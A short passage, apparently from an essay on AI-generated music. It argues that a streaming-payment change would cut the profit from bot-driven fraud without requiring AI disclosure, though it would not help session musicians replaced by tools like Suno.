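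This would remove most of the profit from fraud without requiring anyone to label a song or prove how they made it. It also weakens the royalty argument for disclosure, since services could protect human musicians from bots without knowing which songs used AI. It wouldn't help the bassist replaced by Suno on a hit, because the song's fans would still be paying the people who didn't hire him.
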